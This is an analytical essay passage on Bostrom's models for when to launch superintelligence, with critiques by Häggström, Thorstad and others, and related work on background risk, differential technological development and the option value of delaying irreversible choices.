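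His simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone's risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy is then 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

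(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the size of the gain. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest risk worth taking would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's next model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people continue to die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year (1 in 40). His formula for the best launch date implies that one should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

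*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate after it and *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold is 19 percent. Starting from a 50 percent risk, it takes 9.4 years to get there. If research removes only 1 percent each year, the threshold is 69 percent, so a 50 percent risk justifies launching at once. Rapid progress also makes for a short wait, because the work is soon done.

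Bostrom then adds further assumptions. The table lists the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when the initial risk is 50 percent. Each column keeps the assumptions of the one before it.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Basic model | Later years discounted by 3 percent a year | Life twice as good after the launch | Diminishing returns to extra life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
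| 1 percent | Launch at once | 29.1 years | Launch at once | 4.4 years |
| 10 percent | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90 percent | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

Discounting future years lengthens the wait because most of the benefit comes centuries later. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Success is then less than twice as good as never launching, instead of 35 times as good. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. The paper's 97 percent figure therefore holds only for people who care as much about their thousandth year as about next year.

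A better life after the launch justifies a shorter wait, but only up to a point. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year and people discount at 3 percent, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching immediately at a risk above 34 percent, because waiting improves the chance of getting that life. Discounting lengthened the wait in the earlier case, but it can shorten the wait if life after the launch would be far better than life now, because impatient people will want that life sooner.

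The last column allows for the possibility that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them on the spot. Bostrom models this by making the value of a life proportional to *x*^0.74, where *x* is its length in discounted, quality-adjusted years. The exponent comes from research in health economics, and applying it to lives of 1,400 years is a guess. Without discounting or any gain in quality of life, this adjustment lowers the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model only from 97 to 93 percent.

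The constant death rate may distort the results more than any of these choices. A rate of 2.5 percent would mean 200 million deaths a year in a world of eight billion people, but about 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or just under 0.8 percent. Most people will die in old age, near the end of their remaining 40 years, so fewer would die during a short delay than the model assumes. In the case where the best wait is 9.4 years, a death rate of 0.8 percent would extend it to nearly 20 years and lower the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6. On Bostrom's other assumptions, the best wait is somewhere between the two, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

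*Astronomical Waste* says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. For people alive now, the same reduction is worth a delay of about fifteen months at the actual death rate, or about five months at the model's rate.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already found that selfish people who value their own survival should take bigger risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole, because they also face cancer and old age, which don't threaten humanity's survival. Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, presumably because the techniques could make launching AGI attractive to such people while it was still too dangerous for everyone else.

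### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models so far assume that people could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom's more elaborate version separates the years before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its precursors. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work, so he expects rapid progress in safety at first, followed by diminishing returns.

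In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and research removes 10 percent of the risk each year until it arrives. After that, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 10 percent a year for five years and 2 percent a year from then on. If launching today would carry a 20 percent risk, the best pause is 3.6 months, by which time the risk would be about 8 percent. If the risk today were 50 percent, the best pause would be 1.3 years, and at 95 percent, 4.5 years.

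If people can also speed up the first period, before AGI exists, the best plan from a starting risk of 20 percent changes to building AGI as soon as possible and then pausing for 1.3 years. They would launch four years earlier than in the original plan, at a risk of about 10 percent. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down before full deployment. If the risk today were 80 percent, the same scenario would give no reason to hurry. The advice also depends on his assumption that safety research is most productive once AGI exists, and his rates of progress are illustrative rather than measured.

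He also considers what to do if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. He imagines a series of tests, each of which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the scenario above, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from about 15 percent to 11.5 percent. In another scenario, they shorten the pause by about two years. Tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

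Bostrom does not claim that these calculations support any particular policy. A badly designed pause might exempt military projects, push research into less cooperative countries or turn into a permanent ban. Governments might also build a powerful system of control to enforce it.

### Priority for the worse off

Individuals can differ greatly from the average. Someone with a terminal illness can't wait decades for safer technology, as a healthy 20-year-old can. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. Many ethicists accept prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view generally favours an earlier launch, since the old and the sick are badly off and have little time left.

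The argument requires a judgement about who is badly off, which isn't obvious when comparing lengths of life. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to him that the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim merely for having lived less so far. He finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans, which would give the two equal claims.

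A more serious challenge is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that living much beyond seventy adds little. This would justify a considerably longer wait, because the old would have little to gain from superintelligence and the young would risk losing the seventy years that matter. Bostrom suspects that people find the view attractive because old age now brings pain, loneliness and declining abilities, which a successful launch is supposed to remove. Many old people disagree with the view even under present conditions. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

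People also care about one another. A grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren may want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. That may be true among people now alive, but it does not cover concern for people who haven't been born.

### What the critics reject

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out the impersonal perspective, which also counts people who might exist in the future. Bostrom had planned to include it, but he wrote in a note to the LessWrong version that he had set it aside for future work "which might never get done". In the comments there, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct or that he endorses it overall. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament" where several theories share influence.

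In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's statement of scope "a kind of deniability clause". He thought it would let Bostrom disown reckless recommendations as the mere results of a calculation, and that Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis first. Häggström was especially struck that an immediate launch is sometimes optimal in the models at a 95 percent risk. In the basic timing model, that happens only if safety research achieves nothing. But launching at risks of 10 or 20 percent is optimal in the models under much less extreme assumptions, so his alarm doesn't depend on the 95 percent case.

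Häggström also objected that Bostrom counts people's well-being instead of their preferences. He thought most ordinary people would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar objection in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. People want their children to be happy, he wrote, and they want the world not to end and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children conflicts with concern for parents, and that AI might help people understand the world better. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis he had set aside. That is a large concession, because existing people have this preference, and a calculation of what is good for them should arguably include it.

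Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, as another commenter proposed, they could wait almost 20 years in the case where the basic model recommends 9.4. The risk at launch would then fall from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

Another commenter compared the person-affecting stance to that of someone who doesn't want to die but is indifferent to killing others. He added that, under this stance, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If twenty generations had each taken a 10 percent risk of extinction for their own benefit, humanity would have had only a 12 percent chance of surviving them all. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live millennia from now, so the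 stance is closer to ordinary politics than the impersonal one is. He also defended working out what follows from positions that philosophers take seriously. The commenter agreed that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of the population that dies, so the simplest model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97 percent of people die. A commenter argued that almost everyone would find the certain deaths monstrous, and that the gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, since nobody would be left to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the model shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also thought that killing people by lottery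 might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were the same.

Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk, and he criticized Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Kulveit thought the surgery comparison put a social planner in the patient's place. Bostrom responded that one can analyse the options without deciding who should choose between them. That is a reasonable defence of the analysis, but surgery is still a poor comparison for the decision itself, because a heart patient can refuse an operation, whereas a single developer could launch superintelligence without anyone else's consent.

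### Who would die waiting

The same reasoning applies to a long period of moral deliberation. If it delays life-extending technology, it harms people now alive, mostly the old and the sick. Someone with a person-affecting view would have good reason to oppose even a century of deliberation that caused such a delay, because almost everyone now alive would die before the century ended.

But a long reflection would postpone irreversible decisions, such as how to settle space, and not necessarily medicine. If the death rate first fell to the 0.07 percent a year in Bostrom's model, about 93 percent of people would survive a century of deliberation and about half would survive a thousand years, but only about one in 1,300 would survive ten thousand years. The person-affecting view therefore favours deliberating after life-extending technology arrives, but for most people to survive a reflection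 on the scale that Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues describe, the death rate would have to be much lower than in the model.

Bostrom argues that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, they could wait fifty years for safer superintelligence and face no more risk of dying than they now face in less than ten. Once deaths are rare, the main reason to hurry is that people want the benefits sooner. Suppose AGI is already available and the initial risk is 50 percent. If the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years if people discount later benefits by 3 percent a year, and to almost 15 years if they discount them by 1.5 percent.

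Bostrom had gone further in section 3.1 of his 2013 paper, suggesting that calendar time might matter less to individuals after technological maturity. People whose bodies doctors can repair indefinitely, or whose minds run on computers, could have unlimited lifespans. How much life they got would depend on the resources they controlled, not on when they began to use them. For example, a mind could have the same experiences in a thousand years on a slow computer as in one year on a computer a thousand times faster. Such people could spend ten thousand years deciding what to do with the galaxies and lose little, provided that they and most of the resources were still there at the end.

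This arrangement works only if people can obtain longer lives without settling the larger questions first. In the 2026 paper, the longer lives come from superintelligence, and launching it might also determine whose values prevail. Launching it early to save the dying could therefore leave the survivors unable to act on their conclusions, however long they had to think. The paper's models leave out this loss because they count only human extinction as failure. A world where everyone lives for 1,400 years under a bad and permanent set of values counts as a success. Bostrom agreed in the comments that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would be a good way to make a longer wait acceptable to people now alive.

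Another danger is that the waiting never ends. Bostrom notes that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and their successors may then do the same. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but that it is a greater concern if one dominant power or an international body controls the timing. Häggström's requirement of majority consent would not necessarily protect the people who would die during the delay, since at any given time most voters can wait longer than those people can.

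## Safety before speed: the order of technologies and the danger of waiting

Bostrom wanted people to influence the order in which technologies arrive, and to accept a delay when it improves the chance of a good outcome. He never recommended slowing everything down, because some technologies protect people from others, and a general slowdown would delay the protection along with the danger. Waiting is also dangerous, because a war or an asteroid could end civilization while it was still preparing for something else. Over ten thousand years, this risk matters far more than the starlight or galaxies lost by waiting.

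### Changing the order of technologies

In 2002 Bostrom argued that banning a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible, at least while the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban can be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a few factories that break the rules do limited damage. But a single breach of a ban on robots that can copy themselves in the wild could destroy the biosphere. Bostrom thought people have more influence over how quickly different technologies develop, and perhaps over which comes first. He therefore recommended "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous.

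In biology, this means speeding up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it means having defences in place before many independent powers can attack. Bostrom expected destructive replicators to be considerably easier to build than defences against them, which would leave everyone vulnerable until the defences were ready. He thought a development that helps attackers and defenders equally has no net effect on security, unless a responsible country makes it first.

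Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to hasten. He accepted that it was dangerous, but he thought humanity would have to face that danger eventually, and an early superintelligence could reduce other risks. It could advise on policy and shorten the period between the first nanotechnological replicators and adequate defences against them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, except perhaps by helping people copy human minds into computers, if that turned out to be the better route to superintelligence.

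The order in which technologies arrive can affect humanity's chance of survival. Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 10 percent risk of extinction and superintelligence a 20 percent risk, and that a successful superintelligence would remove the risk from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. If superintelligence comes first, the chance is 80 percent. But this assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If hurrying raises its risk from 20 to 30 percent, the chance of survival falls to 70 percent, and letting nanotechnology come first would have been better.

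By the time he published *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom was more worried about hurrying. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarizes his discussion of faster computer hardware. Better hardware would bring machine intelligence sooner, which he thought was probably bad from an impersonal perspective. It would also let people build machine intelligence by brute force, with less understanding of how it worked, and let small and less careful projects compete. Bostrom held the same principle as in 2002, but he had nearly reversed his advice about superintelligence because he now estimated the danger of haste differently.

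Differential development also requires knowing which technologies are protective, and this can be hard to tell in advance. Bostrom's paper describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. They accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and then published the work. Ord and others have warned that people might be more likely to use asteroid-deflection technology to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it, even though the technology looks purely protective. In 2002 Bostrom saw a strong initial case for developing surveillance vigorously, since it helps governments enforce safety rules, but it could also help a government stay in power permanently.

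### The rocket in midair

Sorting technologies is difficult, but Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risks FAQ*, gave five reasons not to try to stop all of them instead. First, some technologies reduce the risks from nature and from other technologies. Second, halting technology for good would be permanent stagnation, which he counted as an existential catastrophe. Third, people may have good reasons to act other than minimizing existential risk. Fourth, an attempt to halt progress would probably fail, and the resulting conflict might leave the world in more danger. Fifth, other ways to reduce the risk take fewer resources. He still thought it made sense to stop or delay particular technologies, such as biological weapons.

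The 2013 paper on existential risk prevention uses a rocket to explain why standing still is not safe. A rocket on the launch pad can stay there for a long time, although wind and weather would eventually destroy it. A rocket in space can also coast for a very long time. But a rocket in midair is burning fuel and will soon run out. Reducing thrust until it hovers makes its state more sustainable, in the sense that it can stay in place for longer, but it will still crash when the fuel is gone. The pilot should keep enough thrust to escape the Earth's gravity, even though this burns fuel faster.

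Bostrom thinks humanity is in a transitional condition, and he concluded that it should look for a sustainable trajectory instead of a sustainable state. A sustainable trajectory is a course that leads to lasting safety, though it may pass through conditions that nobody could maintain for long. A ban on all new technology might make the next century safer but leave people with nuclear weapons and no defence against a large asteroid. Going back to farming without machines would not bring lasting safety either, since such a society could survive for a long time but not indefinitely.

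The rocket comparison is less helpful for deciding how fast to go. Engineers can calculate the best rate at which to burn a rocket's fuel, but Bostrom admitted that nobody knows how to minimize existential risk. A civilization can also slow down in one field while speeding up in another, which a rocket with one engine can't do. Still, the comparison suggests that a civilization should wait until it is safe before spending ten thousand years on reflection, just as a rocket should reach orbit before it shuts off its engine. This is presumably why MacAskill wanted humanity to reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing first.

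### The danger of staying and the danger of moving

*Superintelligence* distinguishes two kinds of risk that delay affects differently. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. If nobody can deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. People therefore have a reason to end a state risk as soon as they can. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition. It generally doesn't grow with the time spent on the step, so whether to hurry or wait depends on whether people can use the time to make the step safer.

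The same technology can create both a step risk and a state risk. The first atomic test was a step risk, while living with nuclear arsenals is a state risk because each year brings another chance of war. If a biological technology allows any small group to kill everyone, the danger continues after its invention.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the distinction to estimate whether delaying superintelligence would make humanity safer. Its guess is that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if that year's other dangers add less than one percentage point. Ord puts the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percent a year, nuclear war, climate change and other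 environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 per century each, and natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. These add up to roughly 0.0032 percent a year, about 300 times less than the gain from a year of research. Even if the guess about research is far too optimistic, these state risks give little reason to hurry.

The argument for hurrying is stronger if it includes other risky new technologies, such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Ord puts all existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6, so these dangers are much larger than the state risks, and a successful superintelligence might remove them. Bostrom made the same argument in 2002. It favours an early superintelligence only if the other technologies would otherwise arrive first and people could not delay them or defend against them.

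Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in *Superintelligence 27*, thought Bostrom might have underestimated the danger of waiting. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, but nobody has seen any sign of a civilization spreading among them, so some step between a lifeless planet and a visible interstellar civilization must be extremely unlikely. If that step is still ahead of us, something probably destroys or stops civilizations at about our stage. A runaway superintelligence is an unlikely cause, because it would presumably spread through space and be as visible as a spreading civilization. On this argument, people should worry more about dangers that come before superintelligence, including ones nobody has thought of. But the unlikely step may well be behind us, perhaps in the origin of life. A reader also replied that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet. The argument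 is too uncertain to put a number on the danger of waiting, but it is a reason not to assume that the list of known state risks is complete.

Background risk also limits how long a delay for safety should last. Suppose a dangerous step would end the background risk if it succeeded, and that research steadily reduces the danger of the step. Bostrom's formula for launching superintelligence then applies, with the chance of extinction in place of the individual death rate and no further risk after a success. One should go ahead once the risk of the step has fallen to

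*P* = *r* ÷ (*r* + *k*),

where *r* is the yearly background risk and *k* is the rate at which research reduces the risk of the step. If the step starts with a 50 percent risk and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is 38 years with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year. With only Ord's natural risk, it is 103 years. If research removes just 1 percent of the risk each year, the two waits become 170 and 848 years.

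These waits are much longer than those Bostrom calculated for people alive now, but much shorter than the tens of thousands of years some people suggest for a long reflection. Once research has removed most of the danger, waiting longer gains little, while the background risk continues. So unless research is extremely slow, a long reflection needs some justification besides making the next step safer.

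### Surviving ten thousand years

If the background risk is a constant *r* per year, the chance of surviving a wait of *D* years is about e^(−*rD*). The table shows this chance for several levels of risk.

| Yearly risk | What it corresponds to | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 10,000 years | Survive 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 percent | Ord's estimate of natural risk | 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent |
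| 0.0032 percent | The state risks listed above | 97 percent | 73 percent | 4 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 1 percent per century | 90 percent | 37 percent | 0.005 percent |
| 0.1 percent | About 10 percent per century | 37 percent | 0.005 percent | Practically none |
| 0.18 percent | Ord's total of 1 in 6 per century | 16 percent | 1 in 83 million | Practically none |

Even at the lowest of these rates, the risk of not surviving a delay matters far more than the starlight wasted during it. At Ord's natural rate, a delay of 10,000 years lowers the chance of survival by 1 percent. If a billion years lie ahead, the same delay uses up only 0.001 percent of the usable time, a thousandth as much. At a risk of 0.01 percent a year, the delay lowers the chance of survival by 63 percent.

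Background risk also shortens the delay that one percentage point of safety can justify, which Bostrom put at more than ten million years. If waiting raises the chance of success from 98 to 99 percent, but humanity must first survive the wait, the delay *D* is worthwhile only when it is less than ln(99/98) ÷ *r*, where *r* is the annual background risk. This limit is about 10,000 years at the natural rate and about ten years at 0.1 percent a year. Bostrom's figure is correct for the loss of resources, which is what he was measuring, but it should not be used to decide how long humanity should wait.

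Humans have existed for around 200,000 years, which gives the estimate of natural risk some support. If the natural risk had been 0.01 percent a year, their chance of surviving that long would have been about 1 in 500 million, compared with 82 percent at Ord's rate. Bostrom warned that such evidence may be misleading, because a species that died out would not be around to observe it. Humanity's long survival provides no similar reassurance about man-made risks, most of which are less than a century old.

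The assumption of constant risk may be too pessimistic, because people could spend part of the wait making themselves safer. If the risk began at 0.1 percent a year but fell by 1 percent of its current level every year, the total chance of extinction would never exceed about 10 percent, however long the wait lasted. A long reflection therefore needs a risk that falls quickly and stays low, since a civilization whose risk stayed constant would have very little chance of finishing.

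### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad has used persistent risk to attack Bostrom's larger claim that preventing existential catastrophe has astronomical value. In *High risk, low reward*, he begins with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk of extinction *R*, and the future has no fixed end. The expected value of the future is then

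*v*(1 − *R*) ÷ *R*.

The whole future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 percent per century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century, and someone reduces this century's risk to 19 percent without changing later risks. If humanity survives this century, it can expect the value of this century and four more, so one extra percentage point of survival probability is worth 0.05 centuries. If the risk were 2 percent per century, surviving would be worth 50 centuries, but the same proportional cut would add only a tenth of a percentage point, so the gain would still be 0.05 centuries. In general, reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century, whatever the initial risk. Even eliminating this century's risk would therefore be worth no more than one century.

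Thorstad argues that a high existential risk makes work on reducing it less valuable if the risk will last, because anyone we save this century will face the same danger in every later one. This is surprising, because people who think the risk is high usually take that as a reason to work on it. The work is worth more if the value of a century grows over time, but its value stays modest when the risk is high. If the *n*th century is worth *n*² times as much as this one, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth this century is worth only 4.5 times as much as this century. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in this and every future century is worth just over half as much as this century.

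Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applied the argument to Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth. Bostrom had treated a reduction in risk of a millionth of a percentage point as very small. But the estimate requires humanity to survive for a billion years, or ten million centuries. Even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long requires keeping the risk below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than many estimates for this century. A reduction in risk that looks tiny over the whole future may therefore require an enormous reduction in every century.

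Thorstad also recalculated Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's cost estimate for a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 percent. On the highest of their three estimates of that risk, the programme costs between 13 cents and $5 for each future year of life it saves. When Thorstad assumed a total existential risk of 20 percent per century, most of which the programme would not affect, the cost rose to between $50 and $200. If the programme lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost is between $250 and $1,000. For comparison, he puts the cost of the best global health programmes at about $100 per year of life.

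### An unusually dangerous period

People who think the risk is high can reply that it won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilizations enter a "time of perils" when they invent technologies that could destroy them. In his account, some destroy themselves, while others learn to limit the danger and become safe. If this is right, surviving the present century could lead to a very long future rather than another century of the same danger.

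Thorstad accepts that this would restore much of the value of reducing risk, provided that the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01 percent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life. The same cut is worth 3 centuries if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, and a tenth of a century if it lasts 50. He compares this to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. It makes sense to work hard to survive if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time that remains.

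Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. One argument that it will is that humanity will become wiser, for instance by acting more as a single community. But some countries already contain more than 5 percent of the world's population. He reasons that uniting the world would make their governments responsible for at most about twenty times as many people, and so give them at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. For the danger to pass, existential risk would have to fall by far more than that.

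Another argument comes from economics. Leopold Aschenbrenner has modelled a society that spends more on safety as it becomes richer, because its people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Under certain conditions, risk in the model rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the cause of risk, while the risks that worry people most come from new technology. The model also assumes that society spends its resources in the best way, but each country would prefer others to pay for safety.

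Settling other planets might also end the danger, but Thorstad thinks it would mainly reduce natural risks, which are already small. A colony on Mars would give little protection against a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth, or against a disease that travellers could carry there. Settlements separated by many light-years might be much safer, but they would come too late to keep the dangerous period short.

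These doubts are reasonable, but they show only that the reply is uncertain. Someone who gives a 10 percent probability to the favourable case above, with two dangerous centuries and then a risk of 0.01 percent, should still value the cut in risk at about 16 centuries. Someone would have to be very confident that no such safe period is coming to conclude that reducing risk has only modest value. Thorstad also leaves aside Bostrom's 2002 argument for wanting a superintelligence early, which was that it could end the dangerous period.

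The case for a long reflection depends on this reply more than the case for reducing risk does. Someone can value reducing risk for the sake of people alive now, even if humanity will always be in danger. But at a constant risk of 20 percent per century, humanity's chance of surviving ten thousand years is about 1 in 5 billion. Even if the risk falls to 1 percent per century, humanity will probably die out before the reflection ends. Anyone who proposes to spend ten thousand years on moral questions therefore has to assume that the dangerous period will end and that the risk afterwards will be close to Ord's natural rate. If safety also requires settling distant stars, people would have to make one of the choices they meant to postpone. Some critics think that security generally requires irreversible choices.

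### Safety and time to think

A society can pause to gain safety without examining its values. A government could delay a dangerous technology for fifty years, use the time to stockpile vaccines and install sensors, and then proceed without anyone having asked what sort of future would be best. Differential technological development only requires people to judge which technologies make a catastrophe more likely, and people with very different ideals can often agree that a virus designed to kill everyone is one of them.

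The two pauses also end for different reasons. A pause for safety should end when more research would no longer reduce the danger enough to make up for another year of background risk. After that, waiting longer makes sense only if people expect to make a better choice later. In the earlier example, waiting raised the share of possible value from 60 to 95 percent, which justified a delay of up to 368 million years. With background risk, the limit is about ln(95/60) ÷ *r*, which is 460,000 years at Ord's natural rate but only about 250 years at his estimate of the total risk today. Reducing the total risk to near the natural rate could therefore give people hundreds of thousands of years to work out which values to choose.

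## Keeping options open while values are uncertain

Bostrom's third piece of advice is to keep options open while humanity is unsure what it values. In "Keeping our options alive", section 3.4 of the 2013 paper, he wrote that people today may not know in any detail what would count as a great success for humanity, and may not even be able to imagine the best outcomes. If so, he argued, they should protect, and if possible strengthen, "our ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly".

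He set four conditions for the state that humanity should try to reach. People should have far more intelligence and knowledge than they do now, and sounder judgement. They should be much better at solving global coordination problems, and have far more powerful technology and more resources. They should also get there without corrupting their values, and preferably with better ones. Coordination and technology increase the number of futures people can bring about, judgement lets them foresee what each would be like, and uncorrupted values make them want the good ones. Without the condition on values, the other three could do harm, because they would help a civilization with bad aims achieve them.

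Bostrom thought the shortest path to this state might not be the best, because a civilization that acquires certain technologies before it has enough insight and coordination may destroy itself. In note 29 he called for continued philosophical deliberation and for avoiding irrevocable mistakes in the meantime. This is close to the long reflection, but he did not say how long the deliberation should last or present it as a separate stage of history.

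The condition on values is hard to apply. Many people in the seventeenth century would have called their descendants corrupt for no longer punishing heresy. Someone unsure what is valuable can't simply check whether later values match her own. But she can look at how values change, and trust changes that come from argument and experience more than those that come from propaganda or from competition that rewards ruthlessness. People will disagree about some cases, but they can use this test without already knowing which values are right.

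### The economics of irreversible decisions

Economists had worked out how to value keeping a choice open long before Bostrom applied the idea to humanity's aims. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the irreversible development of natural land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

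Suppose the road is worth 50 units, and there is a 40 percent chance that later generations will value the forest at 100 and a 60 percent chance that they will not value it at all. A planner who replaces the uncertain value with its average compares 50 with 40 and builds the road. If she waits until she knows, she will build the road in the 60 percent case and keep the forest otherwise, which gives an average value of 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70. She should therefore wait unless the delay would lose more than 20 units of value. Henry proved that planners who use averages this way make irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they are not averse to risk.

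In general, let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the value of taking action *a* when the truth is *s*. Then

value of committing now = max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

value of learning the truth first = E[max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *s*)],

where E is the expected value over the possible truths. The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because someone who learns the truth can still take the action she would have taken in ignorance. The difference between them, 20 in the forest example, is the option value when waiting is free and learning is perfect.

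The OECD uses the term quasi-option value for the gain from delaying an irreversible decision to learn more. The gain requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If a planner could later restore a forest cleared for a road, she would lose little by building now, and if she were never going to learn the forest's value, waiting would only postpone the road. The same reasoning applies to business. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compared this concept with work by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who had found an option value in postponing irreversible investments with uncertain returns.

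Quasi-option value differs slightly from the benefit of waiting. If delay costs 5, waiting is worth 65, which is 15 more than building at once. The quasi-option value is still 20, because a planner who waits and uses what she learns gets 65, while one who waits but ignores what she could learn gets 45. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that this quantity differs from the value of information in the whole decision, though one sets a bound on the other. He added that some of the results change if people can develop part of the land. A civilization could likewise settle only some galaxies.

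Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. This assumption matters more for moral questions and may not hold there, since people might discover whether a way of life is good only by trying it. A civilization that wants to learn would then need to run small, reversible trials while it waits, and banning all new ways of living would remove much of the reason for waiting.

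### Choosing between two moral theories

Imagine a civilization that must decide what to do with the resources within its reach. It gives 60 percent credence to moral theory A and 40 percent to theory B. Acting on the true theory yields 100 units of value, and acting on the false one yields nothing. If the civilization commits now, it should follow A, for an expected value of 60. If it waits, the delay costs 0.1 percent of the value, and its descendants then choose the true theory 90 percent of the time. The expected value of waiting is

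0.999 × 0.9 × 100 ≈ 89.9.

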